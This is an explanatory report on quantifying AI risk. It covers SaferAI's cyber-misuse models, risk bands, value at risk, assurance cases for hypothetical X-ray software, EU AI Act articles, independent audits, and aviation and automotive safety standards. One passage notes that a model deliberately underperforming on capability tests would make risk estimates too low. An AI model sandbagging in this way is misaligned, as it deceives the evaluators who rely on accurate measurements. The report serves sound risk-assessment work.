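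This distribution shows uncertainty about the expected damage, not how much damage will occur in a particular year. Even if the success rate is exactly 2%, there is a 13% chance that all 100 attempts in a year fail. Murray and colleagues describe simulations that also leave out this random variation between years, and they recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately. If one successful attack in 1,000 caused $1 billion of damage, the expected damage without AI would double to $4 million a year, although such an attack would happen only about once in 500 years.

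### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues build these calculations into a method for misuse of AI, which they published in December 2025.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. The lists they use for cybercrime allow 560 combinations, so they pick a few that are plausible and, in most cases, have happened before.
2. **Break each scenario into parameters.** These are the four inputs in the table above. The analysts usually divide the success rate further, into the chance of completing each stage.
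3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The estimates come from historical rates and incident reports, and a specialist reviews them.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** In practice these are benchmark scores. The tasks should resemble the parameter, have a clear order of difficulty, and include some that current AI models can't do.
5. **Estimate what AI adds.** For each of about five tasks, experts suppose that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate what the parameter would then be.
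6. **Aggregate.** A Monte Carlo simulation combines the parameters and the experts.

The team tested the review in step 3 by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and didn't show whether reviewers would catch errors that look plausible.

In step 6, the simulation takes all its values from one expert at a time. Suppose one expert thinks AI will change nothing and another thinks it will triple both the number of attempts and the success rate. Averaging their answers first would double each parameter and so quadruple the damage. Taking one expert at a time multiplies the damage by one and by nine, or by five on average. The second method is better because it preserves each expert's combination of estimates.

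The parameters also show where an increase comes from. In the invented example, more attempts alone would add $1 million and a higher success rate alone would add $2 million, but together they add $4 million. SaferAI's analysts divide up the increase using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. This attributes ln 1.5/ln 3, or 37%, of the increase to the attempts and 63% to the success rate.

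AI companies mostly set thresholds for what their models can do, but these don't show how much harm a safeguard prevents. A risk model can estimate this. If a safeguard kept the AI from half of the 20 groups, the expected damage would fall from $6 million to $4 million, and a regulator could compare the new figure with a limit. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds.

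### Nine scenarios for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators are two benchmarks of computer security tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, the extortion of small companies. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make up to 50 estimates twice, covering ten parameters at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce estimates in the roles of five invented experts.

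In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimates were generally higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since then, so the first result is already out of date. It is also weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the team chose only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

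In the other two scenarios, the estimated damage fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall may come from the arithmetic, because the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI. In the invented example, uncertainty in the inputs raises the average from $2 million to $2.9 million. An estimator who repeated the same four best guesses without ranges would therefore lower the average by 30%, even if AI had no effect on the risk.

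#### People and language models

Both the people and the language model estimated the small-company scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the people's on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the attackers, the attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. The people's estimates of the overall increase were much larger than the model's, sometimes more than ten times as large.

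The language model sometimes estimated less damage for a more capable AI, even though its instructions specified that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The people's combined estimates rose steadily, but they saw all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give rising estimates. One of them gave the same estimate for every task, and another gave a figure that was a third of the one without AI.

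The people also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The distribution of total damage was so skewed that its average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results. A decision-maker who saw only the average would see a number that depends mostly on the highest estimates.

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues checked whether the nine experts did this. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges.

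Nobody knows whether the people or the language model came closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Broad bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think that probabilities cannot be estimated precisely when there is little or no historical data. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, they adapt a method common in nuclear power and aerospace. In their version, assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, which may each span a factor of ten.

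Much of the method involves finding scenarios. Assessors list the AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can act on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine one item at a time at its highest plausible level, keeping the others the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from what the system does well as well as from its mistakes. Then they trace the steps forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and write down their assumptions.

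This method and SaferAI's differ mainly in whether they favor breadth or detail. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but worry that it produces an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Broad bands can hide changes that matter. If one band runs from $1 million to $10 million, the invented rise from $2 million to $6 million doesn't show up, while a rise from $9 million to $11 million looks like a jump to a new level. Bands also widen when assessors multiply them. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's team suggest this formula for likelihood:

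*P*(harm) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse | capability exists) × *P*(harm occurs | misuse)

If assessors know each probability only to within a factor of ten, the result could be anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

Such a range is still useful if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument about human extinction. In it, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil explains that industrial companies often round probabilities to one in 10, one in 100 and so on, so that they can compare hundreds of risks. The essay takes the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5–10% chance of extinction, and argues that the risk would be extraordinary even if the true figure were a few powers of ten lower. By comparison, the physicist Arthur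 Compton decided that he would leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

The physicists could then calculate that chance because they understood the laws involved. The AI figure summarizes opinions and, as the essay acknowledges, covers the whole field rather than one project in one year. The argument doesn't depend on a precise number, but it does depend on those opinions being within a few powers of ten of the truth.

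### Value at risk

A bank's "value at risk" is the loss it expects not to exceed with a given probability, such as 95%. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) applies the idea to AI. In its hypothetical example, criminals poison an organisation's data so that its software favours men over women. The inputs include one to ten attacks a year, a productivity loss of $1,000 to $8,000 per successful attack, and fines of $4,000 to $14,000 that follow in 60–100% of cases. This amounts to about five successful attacks a year at about $11,000 each. A Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs gives an average annual loss of $55,884, with 10% of results below $30,743 and 10% above $87,879.

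Enríquez then reports a 95% value at risk of $81,589. This can't be the ordinary 95% value, because it is lower than the loss exceeded in 10% of simulation runs. He discarded the lowest and highest tenths of the results and took the 95th percentile of the rest, which is the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10% + 0.95 × 80%). Simulated losses therefore exceed the reported figure about one time in seven. He states the cut-offs, but a manager who saw only "95%" would probably expect one time in 20.

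The example also measures the organisation's losses, not those of the women it treats unfairly. Enríquez argues that harm to people's rights is hard to price, so analysts should instead predict the fines that authorities will impose. If the authorities never imposed a fine, the estimated loss would fall by about 60%, and the women would be no better off. Value at risk may therefore help a company decide how much to spend on protecting itself, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the system is safe for other people.

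### The dispute over quantification

Critics doubt that the experts have any basis for their numbers. The MIRI essay points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data, while AI companies "have benchmarks". Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data link a benchmark score to a parameter such as the number of attackers. They reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement, and that published numbers let other experts see where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate. Discussion and averaging can reduce individual errors, but they don't supply knowledge that the whole group lacks.

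It is also unclear how far to break a question down. Experts find narrow questions easier, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed breakdown will miss some routes to harm that an expert might allow for when judging the whole. It can also miss how attackers and defenders react. If the doubled success rate attracted 50% more groups, the invented $6 million would become $9 million. If defenders improved enough to bring the success rate back to 2%, it would be $3 million. SaferAI's cyber models don't include either reaction. Analysts could ask the same experts to estimate the total as well as the parts. A large gap between the two would suggest the breakdown had left something out.

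A benchmark task may be a poor guide to a real attack. For example, neither benchmark tests how well AI can deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it. The method also assumes that an AI model that can solve one task can solve all the easier ones. On BountyBench, the best system solved five tasks, which the team's difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. To fit this into their risk model, the team added the five ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. This rule is simple and repeatable, but the real system solved only two of those 14 tasks, and the other three it solved were harder.

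Murray and colleagues defend benchmarks as cheap, repeatable and usable for AI models not yet built. They would like to add other evidence, such as incident reports, as it becomes available. They warn that every scenario will underestimate the risk if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities or the model deliberately underperforms. Adding more scenarios based on the same benchmarks would not reduce this error.

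Murray and colleagues accept that their selection of scenarios favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. They could have added a term for unlisted causes, like the "other" scenario Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but set it to zero for simplicity. The nine results therefore don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would be sensible to use the broader method of Wisakanto's team to search for scenarios and SaferAI's method to study the most serious ones in detail.

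Finally, a figure such as $6 million can look like a measurement when it is a product of guesses. Supporters of quantification reply that words can mislead just as badly. Enríquez thinks checklists and coloured risk charts have turned much of AI risk management into a placebo. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of ten times more damage is easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significantly" more. This is the best argument for using numbers, but it holds only if someone later compares the forecasts with what happened.

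### What could show a model to be wrong

Agreement between two sets of estimators is not enough, because both could be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly estimates show no rise, Murray and colleagues would count that as significant evidence against the model and review its parameters.

Smaller effects are harder to check. In the invented example, the 90% range for expected damage without AI is $0.5 million to $8 million. If the range with AI is three times as high, it is $1.5 million to $24 million. Observed damage of $4 million would fall within both ranges, so it would be little evidence against either forecast.

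Counting attacks is a better test of the forecasts than adding up damage, because one expensive attack can dominate a year's total. The best guesses in the example imply two successful attacks a year without AI and six with it. If attacks occur independently, a year with exactly two successful attacks is about six times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, and two such years are about 37 times as likely. The test requires a record of attacks, which victims often don't disclose. Failed attempts are even harder to count, so the success rate may remain uncertain even when the number of successes is known.

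Analysts can also test the experts by asking questions whose answers will be known within a few months. If an expert gives ten ranges with 80% confidence, about eight should contain the right answer. If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are unrelated, the chance that three or fewer ranges contain it is less than one in 1,000. Failing the test would be a good reason to widen that expert's ranges, though passing it would not prove that the expert can judge an AI model that nobody has built.

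One of SaferAI's models predicts that the number of extortion attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all the BountyBench tasks. Outsiders could check this, because the rise would be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Murray and colleagues also want to register predictions before controlled studies of how much AI helps people. They warn that it will be hard to attribute a change in real attacks to a particular level of AI ability, because AI keeps improving while the attacks are being counted. Defences also change. If AI doubled attackers' success rate and better defences halved it, the rate would stay the same, and the forecast would look wrong even if the experts had judged the AI correctly.

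## Combining the evidence and having it checked independently

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has checked its labels, hashed its files, tested the software, set a drift alarm and estimated the harm. It still has to decide whether these results together justify switching the software on. An assurance case puts the reasoning behind this decision in writing so someone else can look for any weak steps.

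### A case for the X-ray software

The case starts with a top claim precise enough that it could be shown to be false. In this example, the claim could be that the software's misses will lead to an average of no more than five late treatments a year among the 200 patients a year who can't safely wait. The claim covers adults, the hospital's three current machines and the software version the vendor tested. It rests on five subclaims.

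| Subclaim | Main evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 99% of the test labels are right | Radiologists re-read 300 at random and found no errors | Urgent X-rays that nobody labelled as urgent never entered the test |
| 2. Nobody has tampered with the data or the model | Signed hashes match | Somebody changed labels before the first hash |
| 3. In normal conditions, the software misses at most 5% of urgent X-rays | 12 misses in 400, an upper limit of 4.8% | All 400 showed collapsed lungs, and other findings are urgent too |
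| 4. Unnoticed shifts affect at most 15% of urgent X-rays, and the software misses at most 20% of those | A drift alarm, tests at other hospitals, specialists' estimates | The alarm tracks only average brightness |
| 5. Routine reading catches at least 80% of the misses in time | A log of when radiologists opened each X-ray | Radiologists may look less carefully at X-rays low on the list |

The last three subclaims supply the inputs to the earlier X-ray calculation. It now gives 2.9 late treatments a year instead of 2.6, because the case uses the highest of the three specialists' estimates for shifts. The first two subclaims aren't inputs, but without them there is little reason to believe the third subclaim.

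Safety engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a month in which the software misses ten urgent X-rays. Others show that the evidence supports the claim less well than it seemed to. Suppose 100 of the 400 test X-rays are found to have been in the training data too, and all 12 misses were among the other 300. This discovery doesn't change the software, but it raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 4.8% to 6.4%, so the evidence no longer supports the third subclaim.

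The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or record the doubt and have a named person accept it. For the third subclaim, the hospital could collect test X-rays that show other urgent findings or restrict the whole case to collapsed lungs.

A safety case differs from a risk model, although it usually contains one. A risk model may show that the software is too dangerous to use, whereas people write a safety case to show that the software is safe, and they may leave things out. The top claim above, for example, counts only late treatments that result from the software's own misses. It leaves out patients with misplaced feeding tubes who wait longer because of the software. Even if all five subclaims are true, the hospital could be doing more harm than it thinks.

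### How doubt adds up

If the hospital is 95% confident in each of the five subclaims, and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Independence is an assumption, and the hospital may have no grounds for it. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so that exactly one subclaim is false whenever anything is wrong, and the five doubts of 5% add up to 25%. In general, if *dᵢ* is the doubt about subclaim *i*,

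*P*(all true) ≥ 1 − Σᵢ *dᵢ*

The hospital is therefore guaranteed a joint confidence of only 75% in the five subclaims. At the other extreme, if one hidden fault would make all five false together, joint confidence would be 95%.

The difference between 77% and 75% hardly matters, but it grows with the number of subclaims. For 20 subclaims, each held at 95% confidence, assuming independence gives 36% confidence in all of them together, while the guaranteed minimum without that assumption is zero. To be 95% sure of all five subclaims without assuming independence, the hospital needs 99% confidence in each. If the evidence is a run of tests without a failure, raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests. For example, supporting a miss rate below 5% takes 90 cases without a miss instead of 59.

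These figures describe the subclaims, and the top claim can still be true when a subclaim is false. If the software missed 10% of urgent X-rays in normal conditions, twice what the third subclaim allows, the calculation would give 4.6 late treatments a year, still under five. If routine reading failed to catch 40% of the misses, twice what the fifth subclaim allows, it would give 5.8, which is over five. The hospital should therefore put more effort into finding evidence on reading times than into measuring the miss rate more precisely.

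The sum also leaves out doubt about the argument itself. Nobody can assign 5% to a defeater that nobody has thought of.

### Whether confidence should have a number

Supporters of quantification can point to that arithmetic. A case in which every subclaim has "high confidence" sounds solid, and a reader may not notice the nearly one-in-four chance that something in it is wrong.

Critics reply that most of the inputs are made up. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed the methods then available and showed that they could give implausible results. They also noted that the inventors usually supported their methods with an illustrative example instead of an experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* that no single measurement can capture confidence. They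 propose that an assessor consider whether the argument is sound, how hard people have tried to defeat it, and which doubts remain.

The X-ray case partly supports the critics. The hospital can calculate its confidence in the third subclaim by counting, but its 95% for the fourth would be the opinion of three specialists. Joint confidence also depends on how the authors divide the argument. If they split the first subclaim into three parts and hold each at 95%, it falls from 77% to 70%, although nothing about the software has changed. An author who wants a higher figure can merge subclaims.

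The arithmetic is probably more useful as a warning than as a certificate. A low total is a good reason to look for more evidence. A high total is only as reliable as the input that is hardest to count, so anyone who publishes one should also publish where each number came from.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI that roughly match the parts of this case. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and many that are part of regulated products. If the hypothetical hospital were in the EU, its software would probably fall under the regulated products group, as a medical device. The duties below fall mainly on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

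**Article 9**, on risk management, requires the provider to identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks, and to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The provider must keep doing all of this for as long as the system is in use. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable", in the wording reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. An earlier draft would have required providers to reduce risks as far as possible by any means.

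Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Davenport (2025), convenor of a working group on the standards, quotes this central requirement in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Providers must also examine the data for biases and gaps.

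The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model fail. If a system keeps learning while in use, they must also address feedback loops, in which its biased outputs become later inputs.

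None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. The amendment does not change the text of Articles 9 and 15. It moves the permission to use sensitive personal data for finding bias out of Article 10, and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI. Some products may still face fewer requirements, because the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection.

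A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Providers may ignore the standards and interpret the law themselves, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains, but then the presumption doesn't apply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025.

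The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still under development. A provider could therefore get official recognition for its procedures before any harmonised standard existed for its risk management, its data or its system's accuracy.

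### What the law leaves unmeasured

The three articles contain no numbers for accuracy, label errors or acceptable risk. This is understandable because the law covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but it leaves the decisive judgements to the provider, and to an outside body where the law requires one. The invented vendor could declare an AUROC of 0.94 as its accuracy metric without telling the hospital how many collapsed lungs the software misses at the chosen cut-off. The articles also do not require anyone to state how confident they are in a declared figure, so 97% from 30 X-rays and 97% from 3,000 look the same in the instructions. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually fill some of these gaps.

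Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying adequate technical information. In the X-ray calculation, the largest single improvement came from faster routine reading. That depends on how many radiologists the hospital employs at night, which the vendor can mention in the instructions but can't change.

Older systems may be entirely exempt for a time. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy software in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act.

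### What an outside assessor needs to see

The vendor wrote the case and wants the sale, so the hospital has good reason to want someone else to check it. An assessor can't do most of that work from the case alone. To check the first subclaim, the assessor needs the images and a radiologist to re-read them. Checking the second requires the provenance record and a copy of the latest hash from someone other than the vendor. For the third, the assessor needs the result for each X-ray, the cut-off, and a list of every test the vendor ran, including those it didn't report. Checking the fourth and fifth requires the hospital's logs, which the vendor may never have seen.

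Vendors often refuse to share this information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists access to information as one of four barriers to the market, along with quality, skills and innovation. Companies worry about trade secrets, and those that haven't been told what an assessor needs may fear that sharing too much will compromise security. The roadmap also counts 524 assurance companies in a market worth about £1 billion in 2024, but describes the quality of what they sell as unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues one.

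The government considered certifying assessors' methods or accrediting their firms, but decided that the market was too young for either and chose to start by developing a profession. A consortium of professional and standards bodies will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that each type of assessment requires. The map would be the most useful to the invented hospital, because the hospital could write those information requirements into its contract before buying anything. The map would still be voluntary, although the government plans to look at ways of putting the resulting good practice into effect. A separate £11 million fund will support new methods of assurance.

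Kim and colleagues have built a more detailed procedure. It includes a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from managers to the people the system affects, a rubric of good practice, and a template for the final report. They tried it on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The procedure revealed problems specific to each system. This is early evidence that people can use it, but the researchers ran both trials themselves. They also didn't test whether better processes lead to better systems, which they treat as a widely accepted premise, so an assessor who finds excellent paperwork at the invented hospital should still re-read some X-rays.

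#### When the assessor sees more than the public

An assessor with good access may not be able to publish what it found. Suppose the invented vendor opens its internal records to an assessor. The assessor concludes that the software misses 6% of collapsed lungs, not the 3% the vendor reported. Before publication, the vendor removes most of the strongest evidence because publishing it would help competitors.

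The assessment is still worth having, since an outsider without the internal records would have struggled to find the error. But unlike readers of an ordinary scientific paper, its readers can't check the 6% against the evidence that mattered most for it, so they have to trust the assessor's judgement and independence.

The vendor may have a good reason to keep some evidence private, and there are remedies other than full publication. The assessor could give one conclusion based on everything it saw and another based only on what it can publish, so that readers know how much depends on the unpublished evidence. A second assessor could examine the same material and report separately. Similarly, the hospital can't publish patients' X-rays, but it could let two rival assessors look at them under a confidentiality agreement.

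Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California and New York require such developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't require anyone independent to check what they disclose. None of these laws would apply to the vendor of a small X-ray model.

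### When to reopen the case

An assurance case applies to a particular system in a particular place, so whoever writes it should list in advance the changes that would require reopening it. The subclaims are a good guide to what belongs on the list, since a change usually affects only some of them.

- **Data.** A new scanner reopens the third and fourth subclaims, because nobody has tested the software on its images. A new guideline on which collapsed lungs are urgent reopens the first subclaim as well, because labels that used to be right may now be wrong.
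- **Model.** A vendor's update reopens the third and fourth subclaims even if the vendor describes it as minor, and the hospital needs a new hash for the second. The hospital can keep its old test X-rays and run them again, unless the vendor has trained on them in the meantime.
- **Use.** Opening a surgical ward, adding children or letting doctors treat a low score as an all-clear reopens the top claim itself. In the last case, routine reading may no longer catch the misses, although the software, scanners and patients are all the same.
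- **Surroundings.** If the hospital cuts its night staff from two radiologists to one, the fifth subclaim goes, and it was the one with least room for error.

The EU's rule for older systems is narrower, because only a significant change to a system's design ends its exemption. A new scanner or a smaller night shift would not end it, though either could make the test results irrelevant. A vendor might also put off a useful improvement to keep the exemption.

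Monitoring finds unannounced changes, provided that each result is checked against the subclaim it bears on. Late treatments are too rare to be a good signal. Even if the true average were 5.8 a year, above the limit in the top claim, about one three-month period in four would have none. Misses are more frequent. If all five subclaims hold, the hospital should expect at most three or four misses in three months, and nine or more would happen only about 1% of the time. The hospital could therefore agree beforehand to reopen the third and fourth subclaims if there are nine misses in three months, and to read every X-ray in order of arrival until the cause is known.

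Good results also go back into the case, but they add confidence slowly. If the hospital collects another 200 X-rays comparable to the 400 in the vendor's test and the software misses six of them, the upper limit on its miss rate falls only from 4.8% to 4.4%. The new results count only if the software version and conditions have stayed the same. If the vendor retrains its model on the hospital's new reports, it also has to check that the labels don't repeat the software's mistakes because radiologists trusted a low score.

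Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale. The 2026 amendment dropped the planned compulsory monitoring template to give providers more flexibility. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template. That is three months before the first high-risk rules apply, so a provider that waits for them will have little time to decide which monitoring results should reopen its case.

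## Risk models for AI in aviation, road transport and nuclear power

The hypothetical hospital can count how many of its 200 most urgent patients it treated too late last year, but an aircraft manufacturer can't rely on counting crashes caused by a faulty flight computer, because there should be none in the whole life of the fleet. Aviation, road transport and nuclear power have each developed ways to reason about deaths that are rare or have not happened yet, and machine learning causes a different problem in each.

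### Aviation: one in a billion

In aircraft certification, the most serious harm is a "catastrophic failure condition", which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board. Exposure is measured in flight hours. AMC 25.1309, the European guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, requires each such condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

The number comes from a rough calculation. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally:

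10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to each condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. An aircraft with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have a catastrophic system failure once in 10 million hours.

Engineers use fault trees to divide each condition's allowance among components. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if three hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the combined chance is one in a billion. But if a single event that disables all three occurs once in 10 million hours, the aircraft misses the target by a factor of 100. Such an event occurred in 1989, when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems.

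Regulators rely partly on multiplying failure probabilities, but they also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. As Touzet and colleagues note, an aircraft must also be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

Data on component failures are plentiful, because airlines record how often pumps and valves fail. Software, however, doesn't wear out, and its faults are mistakes in design. Engineers normally set a development assurance level according to how bad a failure would be, rather than giving those mistakes a probability. At the strictest level, developers have to trace each requirement down to the code that implements it and test every decision in that code. Flight experience alone can't confirm that the software meets the one-in-a-billion target.

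#### What replaces the requirements

Engineers cannot trace a requirement such as recognising a runway to the code of a neural network, because no line of code implements it. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, concludes that requirements-driven certification is unsuitable for systems whose behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an equivalent for these systems, called learning assurance.

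Suppose a manufacturer wants to certify a camera system that helps pilots find the runway. The developers begin by defining its operating conditions. They first describe how pilots will use the system. They then set an operational domain for the whole system, for example daylight landings at 50 named airports. Finally, they set an operational design domain for the AI component, which might specify the angle of the sun and how large the runway appears in the image.

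These conditions determine which data the developers need. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on how representative the data are. Developers must also show that the model works on new data from the same domain and tolerates small disturbances. They must control changes to the model, monitor its performance in service and connect this evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment.

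Translating the aircraft's operating conditions into those of the AI component is the weakest step. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on it. Later checks could all miss a mistake made here. If the operational domain includes rain but nobody translates that into water drops on the lens, the training and test data will both lack them, and the system will pass its tests anyway.

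EASA's AI rules are still proposals. The first, published in November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act, covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on technical guidance for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and for "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

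EASA insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations, but its September paper sets no failure rate for a learned component. Ordinary software is treated the same way, with developers following a prescribed process instead of demonstrating a failure rate. This approach is harder to justify for a neural network, because its developers can measure its error rate, which is usually far too high. Suppose the runway system misplaces the runway once in 1,000 landings, and an independent radio aid misses one in 1,000 of those errors. With one landing per flight hour, an undetected error would occur once in a million hours. If every such error were catastrophic, the aircraft would need another independent safeguard that failed no more than once in 1,000 times, to reduce the rate to once in a billion hours.

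A pilot could be that safeguard, but only with enough time and information to notice the error. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also applies the idea of independent checking to AI tools that organisations use on the ground. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

### Road transport: three standards for one crash

In road transport, the harm is a crash, an injury or a death, and exposure is usually measured in miles. There is far more data than in aviation. Americans drive over 3 trillion miles a year, with a little over one death per 100 million miles. No regulator has chosen that level as acceptable. The car industry's standards call for the absence of "unreasonable risk", so developers of driverless cars usually compare them with human drivers.

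The standards divide up the causes of harm.

- **ISO 26262** covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe it could be, how often the car is in that situation, and whether the driver could control it. The ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D. At level D, the target for random hardware failures is less than one per 100 million hours for each safety goal.
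- **ISO 21448** covers performance limits, where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as well as foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They then try to reduce the known hazardous situations and search for the unknown ones.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers causes specific to AI, such as gaps in training data. It adapts the other two standards to components that learn.

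Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for a wheelchair user at dusk. If a memory chip corrupted the image, the cause falls under ISO 26262. If the camera worked as designed but could not capture enough detail in low light, it falls under ISO 21448. If the image was clear but the training data contained almost no wheelchair users, ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful of the three.

In practice, these categories can overlap. Missing training data also cause a performance limitation, so the last case falls under ISO 21448 too. An investigator may find that the image was rather dark and that the training data contained few wheelchair users, but be unable to tell which mattered more. The company should therefore analyse the whole event rather than leave each cause to a separate team.

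Machine learning also makes it harder to define a fault as a departure from the specification, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The controllability rating in ISO 26262 can lower the required safety level if most drivers could avoid the harm, but a driverless car has nobody to do so.

#### Counting crashes

Companies can partly make up for the missing specification by counting crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied Waymo's driverless taxis up to the end of January 2025. The taxis had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark on all three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death.

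The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

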